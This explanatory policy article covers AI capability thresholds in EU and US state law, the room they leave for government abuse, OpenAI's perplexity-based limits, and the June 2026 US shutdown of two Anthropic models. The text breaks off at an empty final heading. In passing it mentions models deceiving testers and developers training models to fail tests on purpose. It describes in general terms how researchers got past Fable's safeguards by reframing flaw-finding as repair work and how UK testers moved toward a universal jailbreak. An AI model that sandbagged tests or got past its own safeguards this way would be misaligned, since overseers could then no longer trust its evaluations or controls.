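# Capability Thresholds in AI Regulation and Their Potential for Government Misuse

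## What is a capability threshold, and what happens when a model crosses one?

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability in an artificial intelligence (AI) model, shown by tests or expert judgement, above which the model falls under special rules. Lawmakers worry about abilities such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, breaking into computer networks and operating outside the developer's control. Governments began setting thresholds in 2023, but because dangerous ability is hard to measure, most based them instead on the amount of computing used to build a model or the size of the company behind it. By late 2026 the European Union and three American states (California, New York and Illinois) had enacted rules that apply only above a threshold. The threshold's position determines which developers answer to the government for their models. An official with the power to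 set or move it can use that power to protect the public, or to put pressure on a developer whose conduct or speech the government dislikes.

### Models, weights and safeguards

The models covered here are general-purpose systems that produce text, computer code and much else on request. To train one, a developer uses software that feeds the model a vast amount of text, split into word fragments called tokens, and gradually adjusts the model's internal numbers until it predicts the next token well. These numbers are called parameters, or weights, and a large model has hundreds of billions of them. Further training turns the predictor into a useful assistant, partly through reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that succeed at a task. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model.

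Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and let customers send requests over the internet. Others publish the weights for anyone to download. The difference matters a lot to regulators because a company can switch off a model on its own servers, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have copied. A company that hosts its model can also add safeguards, meaning filters, refusals and limits on access. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets past these safeguards. A skilled user who downloads the weights can often remove the refusals by retraining the model.

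A legal definition may disregard a model's safeguards because safeguards can fail. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 covered a model with dangerous abilities even if its developer had added safeguards to stop users from accessing those abilities. Biden issued the order in October 2023, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

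### Compute, tested ability and company size

A compute threshold is set by the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), not by the speed of the computation. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about 6 × parameters × training tokens. The factor of six comes from the operations each parameter is used in for every token, roughly two when the model makes its prediction and about four more when the software calculates the correction.

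Take a model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

6 × 10^11 × (1.5 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^24 FLOP

That is just under the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Trained on 20 trillion tokens, the same model would use 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP and exceed it. California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP is more than eight times that amount, and the model would need about 167 trillion tokens to reach it.

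The rule of thumb leaves out the later stages of training. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) cites industry estimates that these stages take 10 to 20 percent of a model's total training compute. At 20 percent, the first model above comes to about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, so it crosses the European threshold only if the rule counts the later stages. Drafters must also decide whether to count the compute another model used to generate training text, and whether to count work twice when a training run crashes, restarts from a saved copy and repeats it.

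A threshold based on tested capability targets the danger more directly. The 2023 order's main definition covered models with "high levels of performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security", and gave weapons, hacking and evasion of human control as examples. But somebody must choose the tests and interpret the results, and the tests can overstate or understate what a model can do. A threshold based on company size avoids testing by using revenue or research spending, which appear in a firm's accounts but don't measure any particular model's capabilities.

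Drafters often combine these, and joining them with "or" covers more models than joining them with "and". The May 2024 version of SB 1047, a California bill, covered models above 10^26 FLOP *or* models that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as a 2024 model of that size, which extended it to small but capable systems. The final version dropped the performance test and covered only models above 10^26 FLOP *and* above $100 million in training cost, which narrowed it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

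### The lines now in law

| | Model line | Company line | Who can move the line | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Presumption above 10^25 FLOP | None | European Commission | August 2025 |
| California, SB 53 | Above 10^26 operations | Over $500 million yearly revenue, for the fuller duties | Legislature | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Above 10^26 operations | Over $500 million yearly revenue, for the fuller duties | Legislature | January 2027 |

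The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high impact capabilities" and so poses systemic risk. The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold as posing systemic risk. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of frontier-AI laws, describes a lower tier at 10^23 FLOP, where developers must provide only technical documentation and a copyright policy.

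SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, replaced the bill Newsom had vetoed. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the statute, defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, including those used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A "large frontier developer" is a company that trains such a model and, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. The act took effect on January 1, 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025).

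Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amendment to it in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the amendment replaced a compute-based definition of a large developer with California's revenue test. The definitions in the amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, match those in SB 53 almost word for word.

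It is hard to establish how many models these thresholds cover. CSIS cites a count by the research group Epoch AI, which in May 2026 tracked three models above 10^26 FLOP (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and around fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. CSIS infers that the state laws would in practice reach only xAI and OpenAI, which made those three. That inference probably goes further than the count supports, because the count can include only models for which Epoch has an estimate. Mythos, the Anthropic model whose skill at finding software flaws alarmed the White House in April 2026, is not among the three, and the list doesn't show whether it fell below the threshold or had no public compute figure. It is much harder for outsiders to check a model against a compute threshold than for the company that trained it.

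### The ladder of consequences

The possible consequences of crossing a threshold are, roughly from mildest to most severe, a duty to report, a duty to publish a safety plan, outside testing, a need for permission to release the model, recall, and a ban on training. Legislatures have mostly enacted the milder ones.

**Reporting.** A frontier developer in California has 15 days to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident", such as a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury. New York allows 72 hours. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, both states require the developer to warn the authorities within 24 hours. These duties apply to all frontier developers, including those below the revenue line. Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks they find in their internal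 use of their models.

**Published safety plans.** Large developers must publish a "frontier AI framework" that describes how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. Both states define this as the risk that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also contribute in one of three ways: by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading control.

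Under American state law, developers write their own capability thresholds, in the strict sense of the term. A developer's framework must describe the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model could be catastrophically dangerous. The state's own thresholds, set in FLOP and dollars, only determine which companies must write a framework. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a company that breaks its own framework; in New York the maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Neither statute lets officials block a model because they think it is too dangerous.

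**Outside testing.** California and New York require large developers to disclose how far they used outside evaluators, but don't require them to use any. CSIS reports that both legislatures considered making outside evaluation compulsory but decided against it. Illinois went further in July 2026 with its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). That requirement starts on January 1, 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The auditor checks whether the company complies with the act, which is narrower than testing the model for danger. At the federal level, an executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary framework for companies to give the government access to models before release.

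**Permission to release.** OpenAI advocated licences for powerful models in 2023, but none of the three states requires one. New York does bar large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. But the statement covers matters such as ownership and contact details, and the act doesn't let the state refuse one because of what a model can do. Operating without a statement costs $1,000 a day. Older security laws give the government broader power. CSIS notes that on June 12, 2026, the federal government issued an export control directive, which needed no frontier-AI statute, blocking non-US citizens from Mythos and a second Anthropic model, Fable.

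The EU AI Act allows the Commission to request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and to fine providers that refuse. In the United States, SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. This "kill switch" requirement was among the bill's most controversial provisions, and CSIS found no such requirement in the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York.

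**A ban on training** exists only in very recent proposals. On December 7, 2026, California legislators introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, and SB 11, an outright moratorium. According to Mowshowitz's *RTFB* (2026), SB 27 would cap the share of computing that developers may put into AI research, delay the use of new models for that research, and possibly set absolute limits on capability. Mowshowitz, an AI policy writer who supports the bill, acknowledges, "The government decides where those limits move over time." A draft federal bill would instead override state laws on model development for three years, Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports, but no one has formally introduced it.

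### Why draw a line, and why some would draw it around companies

A threshold lets regulators concentrate on the few very capable models from which catastrophic risk, if it comes, will probably come first. A rule for every piece of AI software would burden small firms with paperwork and spread a few expert regulators thin. California's legislature gave this reason in SB 53, saying it wanted to track the frontier "while avoiding burdening smaller companies". A threshold also helps when policymakers don't yet know enough about the risks. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how to implement SB 53, describes a dilemma in which acting early risks locking in bad policy and acting late leaves the public exposed. Light duties on the most advanced developers produce evidence in the meantime.

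Training compute became the preferred measure because capability tends to rise with it and developers can estimate it before training starts, so they know in advance whether the law will apply. A precise number also protects developers. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* points out that a vague definition leads some companies to overcomply out of caution and others to break the law by accident. But the same paper calls compute a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk, and either proxy can be inaccurate.

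Ball and Ramakrishnan think the first link had already weakened by September 2024, when OpenAI released o1, which improved its answers by reasoning for longer before replying. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding, though its training almost certainly used less than 10^26 FLOP. Lowering the threshold would catch such models along with many harmless ones, and a company that knows the threshold can plan its training to stay just below it.

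They are equally critical of capability triggers. Dangerous abilities may appear midway through training, when they are hardest to assess. Worse, if finding a dangerous ability brings a company under the law, the company has a reason not to look for one.

Their alternative, which Ball co-wrote before joining the White House science office, is to regulate the company. Their sample text covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the past calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They compare AI developers to banks, whose safety depends on how the whole firm behaves day to day, rather than to drug makers, whose products stay much the same after leaving the factory. A company-wide rule can also cover risks that don't come from any single model, such as a stolen algorithm, a saboteur on the staff, or hundreds of small models working together.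 Legislators can follow a firm's spending more easily than changes in training methods.

Financial thresholds can miss a small firm with a dangerous model. SB 53's findings acknowledge that smaller companies may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that new legislation may then be necessary. A start-up with billions in investment and almost no sales escapes California's fuller duties, which depend on revenue, but a test based on spending would cover it.

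A threshold based on a company's research spending would offer mixed protection against political misuse. Officials have far less room to argue over a sum of money than over a test result. But the Carnegie sample text must also define which research counts, and it does so partly by whether the research aims to build models with reasoning "comparable to or surpassing that of typical human cognition", which is open to dispute. The Carnegie paper also estimates that only five to ten American firms build frontier systems, so whoever sets the dollar figure will know most of them by name.

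## How does a vague threshold give officials room for abuse?

Lawyers distinguish rules from standards. A speed limit of 60 miles an hour is a rule, because a driver can check it against the speedometer and a court can apply it without asking whether the driver was dangerous. "Drive with reasonable care" is a standard, because someone has to decide afterwards how much care was reasonable. A compute threshold is close to a rule. A capability threshold usually works as a standard, even with test scores attached, because officials must make six decisions to apply it. They decide which abilities count as dangerous, which test to use and how hard to try to draw those abilities out, where to put the cut-off, whether the developer's safeguards count, whose models to test, and what to do about a model that fails.

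An official who wants to hurt a developer needs discretion in only one of those decisions. Because honest officials can make mistakes in any of them, outsiders can rarely tell whether a bad decision was malicious. American courts can strike down a law for vagueness partly because of this problem, but a developer may lose months of sales before a court rules.

### Which abilities count as dangerous

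President Biden's Executive Order 14110 left officials room to decide which abilities counted as dangerous. Its definition, which *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* quotes, covered risks to "national economic security" and introduced its three examples of dangerous abilities with "such as". An official could have added a fourth ability without amending the order, by arguing that it threatened economic security.

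European law has similar gaps, according to commentaries by Lenhart, Adams and colleagues on AI definitions. Under the AI Act, a systemic risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. Older software has discriminated against people and manipulated them for decades, so the drafters of the EU's code of practice argued over whether those harms qualify. The act also describes a general-purpose model as one that performs many tasks "competently", but the Commission didn't explain the word in its 2025 guidelines. Even an honest official could read either phrase too broadly or too narrowly.

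A biased official gains most from categories that concern what a model says. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman et al., 2025) recommends thresholds in eight areas. Three are familiar: weapons, cyberattacks and autonomy. The others are persuasion and manipulation, deception, toxicity, discrimination, and socioeconomic disruption. There is a case for including manipulation, because it could do harm on a mass scale, but measuring it requires someone to decide which persuasion is legitimate. A government that dislikes a chatbot's answers about an election can label them manipulative much more easily than it can claim they help someone make a nerve agent.

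### The test and the tester

A model's score depends heavily on the test setup. ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning, not of danger, provides good recent evidence. ARC Prize, which runs the test, gives a model an unfamiliar game without instructions and compares the number of moves it needs with the number a human beginner needs. The model plays through a harness, software that shows it the board, passes on its moves and may keep its notes. Changing the harness can change the score enormously, even though the model's weights stay the same.

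| Model | Score with the plainer setup | Score with another harness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 13.3% | 95.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports GPT-5.6 Sol's jump, achieved with a harness that makes the model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what has happened so far, and plan with it. GPT-6 Astra's standard score comes from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and its score with OpenAI's own harness comes from Constantin (2026), *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, notes that GPT-6.2 Astra's perfect result also needed a special setup; Zvi Mowshowitz, quoting ARC Prize in November 2026, gives its score with the standard setup as 70.3 percent. If a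 law set its threshold at 80 percent, every model in the table would fall above or below it depending on the harness.

Test results also depend on how much effort the tester makes. Suppose a model completes a dangerous task in 5 percent of attempts. A tester who tries fifty times has a 92 percent chance (1 − 0.95^50) of seeing it succeed at least once, compared with 5 percent for a tester who tries once. Zeng and colleagues reran any game that scored below 80, using a stronger model or more reasoning, and kept the better result.

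A biased official can test a friendly company's model once with a basic setup, test a critic's model fifty times with the best harness available, and publish accurate results for both. This is hard to police because intensive testing is often justified, since real attackers will also build harnesses and try repeatedly. An honest tester with a week and only the public version of a model will miss abilities that users find later. Lenhart and colleagues add that sophisticated models may deceive their testers.

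### The cut-off and who can move it

The 2023 order required the Commerce Department to define the technical conditions for reporting and to keep updating them. The final version of California's SB 1047 would have let a state agency reset the compute threshold starting in 2027, but only the legislature could have changed the $100 million cost threshold. In the EU, the Commission can amend the 10^25 FLOP threshold and add benchmarks. It can change its guidelines on what counts as a general-purpose model even more easily, without a new law.

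When few models are near a threshold, officials can move it to target particular developers. Epoch AI counted around fifteen models between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, so an official choosing a new threshold in that range could look up which developers each option would affect. Officials could do the same thing less visibly by changing how compute is counted. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, notes that there is no agreed standard for measuring training compute. Most estimates include only the final pretraining run, while the EU also counts fine-tuning and the production of synthetic data.

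An honest official is more likely to err by leaving the threshold unchanged. According to research the article cites, progress in algorithms is equivalent to doubling training compute every nine months. At that pace, the compute needed for a given ability falls tenfold in about two and a half years. An ability that took 10^26 FLOP in October 2023, when Biden's order set its threshold at that level, would have taken about 10^25 by spring 2026.

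A US agency must normally publish a proposed change to a threshold, invite comments and answer them, which takes from several months to several years. It can move faster by skipping these steps for "good cause", but the public then loses the chance to object before the threshold changes.

Courts offer some protection. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes a 2010 dispute over the phrase "small electric motor" in an energy law. The Energy Department read it to include motors of up to three horsepower, manufacturers objected that anything above one horsepower wasn't small, and a court deferred to the department. Since the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* decision, judges would decide for themselves what "small" means instead of having to defer. But this protects a developer much less if Congress has expressly told an agency to define "frontier model".

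### Whether safeguards count

The 2023 order disregarded safeguards in defining which models it covered, and it included models that someone could "easily" modify to gain a dangerous ability. Both choices are sound for security because a thief who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's filters. But "easily" is vague, so an official could call a month of expert retraining easy for one company's model and difficult for another's.

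A law that credits safeguards gives officials a different opening for abuse. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with extra protection against theft of its weights and against universal jailbreaks, techniques that unlock a model on many subjects at once. A regulator crediting that protection would have had to judge whether it would work. Skilled testers can usually find some jailbreak, so a biased official can demand perfect safeguards from one developer and accept reasonable ones from its rival. Honest officials can also make mistakes, either trusting a filter that fails a month later or holding back a model whose filters would have worked. A legislature could reduce this discretion by telling regulators to ignore safeguards when deciding whether a model needs review and credit them when deciding what to do about it, but someone would still have to judge how good the safeguards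 are.

### Which developers face a test, and which face a penalty

Even a fixed test, run the same way on every model, leaves room for selective enforcement. Suppose, for illustration, that 5 of 100 models are dangerous, and that a test flags 90 percent of the dangerous models but also 10 percent of the safe ones.

Dangerous models flagged: 0.9 × 5 = 4.5

Safe models flagged: 0.1 × 95 = 9.5

The test flags about 14 models, and two thirds of them are safe, though nobody yet knows which. If the agency has the staff to pursue only four, an official must choose them, and a biased official can pick models from companies that criticised the government. Each of those models did fail the test, so each case looks sound by itself. The unfairness is visible only by comparison with the ten models the agency left alone, and a developer fighting its own case may never learn about those, especially if the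 results or the threshold are secret. Statistics won't help much either, because there are so few frontier developers that three actions against one company could easily be chance. The official may not even need to act, because a developer that knows its model was flagged has good reason to stay on friendly terms with the official.

Requiring models to fail a second test as well shortens the list. If that test has the same error rates and its errors are independent of the first's, about 4 dangerous models and 1 safe one will fail both, but nearly one in five dangerous models will pass at least one test, compared with one in ten when there is only one test. Two tests often share the same flaws, however, so their errors may not be independent.

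Safety advocates generally prefer to accept more false alarms in order to miss fewer dangerous models. Newman and colleagues, for example, call for thresholds with "adequate margins of safety". If a more cautious version of the test flagged 98 percent of dangerous models and 30 percent of safe ones, it would flag about 33 models, 85 percent of them safe. Compared with the original test, it would find 0.4 more dangerous models and wrongly flag 19 more safe ones. That tradeoff is worthwhile if missing a dangerous model is more than about 48 times as harmful as wrongly flagging a safe one, which is plausible for a model that could help start a pandemic. The security argument for a margin is therefore strong, but the margin also more than doubles the number of companies an official can choose among.

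### The remedy and how long it lasts

Regulators could respond to a flagged model with anything from a request for more information to a ban. If the law doesn't specify which response each test result calls for, an official can ask a favoured company for a better filter and order a disfavoured one with the same result to withdraw its product. Officials can also treat companies differently, with less publicity, by varying how long they hold a model for review. If a "temporary" hold has no end date, they can extend it by stating that the review continues, without finding that the model is dangerous. New models arrive every few months, so a three-month hold can use up most of the time a model is competitive with the leading ones.

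Honest officials face a difficult choice because nobody can undo the release of dangerous weights, but holding back a safe model too long deprives its users of benefits such as finding and fixing software flaws. A remedy can also affect more people than it targets. The June 2026 directive barred only non-US citizens from two Anthropic models, but both went offline worldwide.

### Easy to check or close to the danger

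A compute threshold removes much of this discretion because a regulator can verify the number after training, but the number is only a rough measure of danger. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* explains that more compute lowers a model's prediction error quite smoothly, whereas practical abilities can arrive in jumps. Early versions of GPT-3 could hardly do arithmetic until performance rose sharply at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP, and there was no formula for predicting where that jump would come.

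Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) compares compute thresholds with thresholds that work well in other fields, such as low birth weight in medicine. Unlike compute, those measurements have a direct and well-studied relation to harm. Better data, fine-tuning and new designs all make models more capable without much extra training, and Cohere lists small models that outperform far larger ones. Llama-3 with 8 billion parameters beats Falcon with 180 billion, and Aya 23 with 8 billion beats BLOOM with 176 billion. Cohere has a stake in the argument because it develops models, including Aya, but this doesn't invalidate the comparisons. They show that compute is a poor guide across different generations of models. They are weaker evidence about models trained in the same year with similar methods, which is the comparison a regulator mostly needs.

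Reasoning models such as o1 made the problem worse. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, observes that frontier-AI laws are largely based on the assumption that ability comes from larger pretraining, the first stage of training. A threshold based on training compute doesn't count the computing a model uses for each answer.

Compute is still useful as a first filter, which is how the law journal article recommends using it. If a compute line cut the 100 illustrative models to 20 without losing any of the five dangerous ones, the original test would flag 4.5 dangerous models and 1.5 safe ones, so only a quarter of the flagged models would be safe. A biased official would then have far fewer innocent companies to choose from. But this benefit depends on dangerous models being above the line, which small, capable models make increasingly uncertain.

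### OpenAI's proposal to use perplexity

In late November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a measure that might be as easy to check as compute but more closely linked to ability. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that developers should compare models by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. He suggested "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would commit not to cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. Eight days later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, their plan would require safeguards before each increase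 in capability.

The calculation takes the probability *p* that the model gave to each token that actually came next, and averages the logarithms over *N* tokens:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × [ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N]

Lower scores are better. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one half scores ln 2, or about 0.69. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities as models reach scores of roughly 0.68 to 0.70 on OpenAI's test text.

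The proposal concerns commitments by companies, but a legislature could easily adopt its number. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He praised OpenAI for publishing its figures, released Anthropic's own curve, and called the measure an excellent research tool with three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026), describes these drawbacks.

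Kaplan first objects that perplexity misses reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. GPT-4.5 had a better perplexity than o3 but a lower capability score, 137 against 149, so a perplexity cap would have stopped the weaker model first. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that GPT-4o scored only 127 with roughly the same perplexity as o3. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, finds the same mismatch over a longer period. OpenAI's graph shows little difference in perplexity between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart.

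Kaplan also thinks the measure is easy to game, because a developer can make the number worse with almost no effort and without weakening the model. Ivanov gives an extreme example in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. A model that never outputs the letter Z gives zero probability to any text containing it. Since the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, the model's perplexity on that text is infinite, even though the model could be extremely capable. The remaining objection is that a cap on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that depart from human intentions. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement-learning environments contributed to recent incidents.

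Ivanov also estimated how much a cap could slow progress. Across 19 open-weight reasoning models, capability rose by 6.9 points a year at constant perplexity, compared with 13.3 for the best open models overall. If closed models behave similarly, which is far from certain, a cap could at most halve the pace of progress. That would still be a large effect, so the first objection weakens the proposal but doesn't defeat it. The gaming objection is harder to answer, because a regulator would need to inspect how a company trained its model before it could trust the number.

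Perplexity also leaves officials more choice than the formula suggests. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so Anthropic's score per token comes out lower and its models look closer to any limit. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total of 910 before averaging. One that splits the passage into 1,300 tokens scores 0.70, and one that splits it into 1,600 scores 0.57. Averaging over characters instead would fix this, but an official would still have to choose the test text, and OpenAI's comes from its own codebase.

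Choosing the exact limit would be delicate too. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since. Lowering the limit from 0.70 to 0.68 would have given developers another eleven months to reach it at the older pace, but would give them about seven weeks at the newer one.

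### Can a law do without judgement?

Defenders of flexible thresholds reply that someone has to exercise judgement, and that rigid lines also fail. US export controls from the 1990s support their case. The controls defined a supercomputer by how many millions of theoretical operations it could perform per second, which gave officials little room for favouritism within the rule's terms. But ordinary computers soon passed the figure, the Clinton administration had to raise it repeatedly, and the measure eventually became useless. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes several years in which the controls were ineffective at best.

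Taking discretion away from officials does not eliminate it. In 2025, Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early-warning threshold for cyberattacks. Google itself had chosen the threshold, decided that the model had crossed it, and decided what to do next. Newman and colleagues object to this arrangement because a company has an obvious reason to judge its own product safe. Kaplan's own alternative also requires discretion. He would track perplexity alongside three things that call for judgement: a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how far AI is speeding up AI research.

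A useful threshold needs judgement, as the reply argues, but that doesn't justify vagueness in all six decisions. An agency can publish its counting method, use the same harness and number of attempts for every developer, test models in order of release, and give every hold an expiry date. It can do all of this without knowing what the next dangerous ability will be. The hardest choice is how much of the test to publish. If the agency publishes every question, developers can train their models to pass or to fail on purpose, but if it keeps the questions secret, a developer that fails has to trust that its rivals faced the same ones.

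## Why did two Anthropic models go offline worldwide in June 2026?

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreign nationals access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone that evening. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's client note *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model.

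The department had published no capability threshold, but officials had in effect set one at the level of a single company's product. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), an administration official said afterwards that any model at or above the level of Mythos would have to go through the government before release, and that no rival model had passed that level.

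### Launch, shutdown and return

Mythos 5 and Fable 5 share an underlying model, which Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, a programme in which organisations use the model to find and patch holes in their own software. Fable 5 was for the public and had stronger safeguards, including smaller AI systems, called classifiers, that block requests that look like hacking.

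Relations with Washington were tense before the launch. A few dozen American firms had been using Mythos since April, and officials had approved a list of 111 organisations, many of them overseas, to get access. Anthropic then added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China, according to a Washington Post report cited in *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). A source close to Anthropic said that Anthropic cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked it to, but the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable came out.

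Both models launched on June 9. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had given the government the planned date several times and nobody had objected. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, was on a call with White House officials about something else when he mentioned that his researchers had found a way past Fable's safeguards. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the government's response to Mythos. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning.

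According to a source at Anthropic, the government gave the company 90 minutes at 1 p.m. on June 12 to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" but giving no details. Officials say they had already spent hours asking Anthropic to pull the model. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m. It applied to anyone who was neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, including Anthropic's own foreign staff, and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for disobeying it. Both models were offline by about 10 p.m. Anthropic's less powerful models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

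Two weeks of talks followed. On June 26 Lutnick let more than 100 American institutions use Mythos 5 again, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). He reserved the right to change the list at any time and left the restrictions on Fable in place, as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports. On June 30 he withdrew the order completely, and Fable returned the next day with an extra classifier.

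The withdrawal came with conditions. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman report for Reuters that a letter from Lutnick recorded Anthropic's agreement to report malicious activity and to work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. The obligations that resulted from the order therefore extended beyond the two models it covered. Lutnick could bring back the licence requirement if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments.

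The shutdown also worried American allies. A British member of parliament said that hospitals, companies and researchers in his country had been using Fable, and French politicians called for AI that the US government could not shut off, according to *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026).

### A grave flaw or a routine request?

David Sacks, a presidential adviser and the administration's former AI czar, gave the government's side on June 13. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) summarises his account. Sacks said a partner trusted by both sides had found a way through the guardrails separating Fable from the unrestricted hacking abilities of Mythos. He said the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and "reluctantly" imposed the controls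 when Amodei refused. Sacks argued that a bypass allowing someone to operate a cyberweapon must be serious.

Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said that officials had given it only verbal evidence. It said the demonstration it had reviewed found a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could find without any bypass. A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the issue.

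Katie Moussouris, a security expert whom Anthropic asked to review Amazon's report, largely agreed with the company. Fable had refused an explicit request to look for security flaws but found them when the researchers presented the job as ordinary repair work. An attacker could learn from the repairs where the flaws were, but defenders need the same help every day. *‘Fix this code’* (Kahn, 2026) reports that she thought nobody could meaningfully fix this behaviour without making the model worse for defence. About 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls.

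Anthropic later tested other models on the tasks in Amazon's report. Several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Anthropic also disclosed that Fable had, in one case, written code showing how to exploit a flaw, which its first statement had not mentioned. Every model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including its own much smaller Haiku 4.5.

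If those results are right, Amazon's researchers got nothing from Fable that an attacker couldn't have got elsewhere. But the results don't fully resolve Sacks's worry about the barrier between Fable and Mythos. If testers could partly bypass it within days of the launch, others might bypass more of it.

The best public evidence for that worry came from Britain. Xander Davies leads the red team at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. On June 9 he said his colleagues had made "substantial progress" towards a universal jailbreak. They needed a few hours to get harmful answers to single questions, and two more days to get the model to sometimes carry out several steps of a harmful task. SiliconANGLE, which reported these results in *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026), could not establish whether they influenced the order.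 The results are compatible with Anthropic's statement that no tester had yet found a universal jailbreak, but they suggest that a skilled team could make progress towards one quickly.

Anthropic says the new classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time, so Sacks was right that the company could do something about it. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding, so Moussouris was right that a fix would have drawbacks.

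### What an "is informed" letter does

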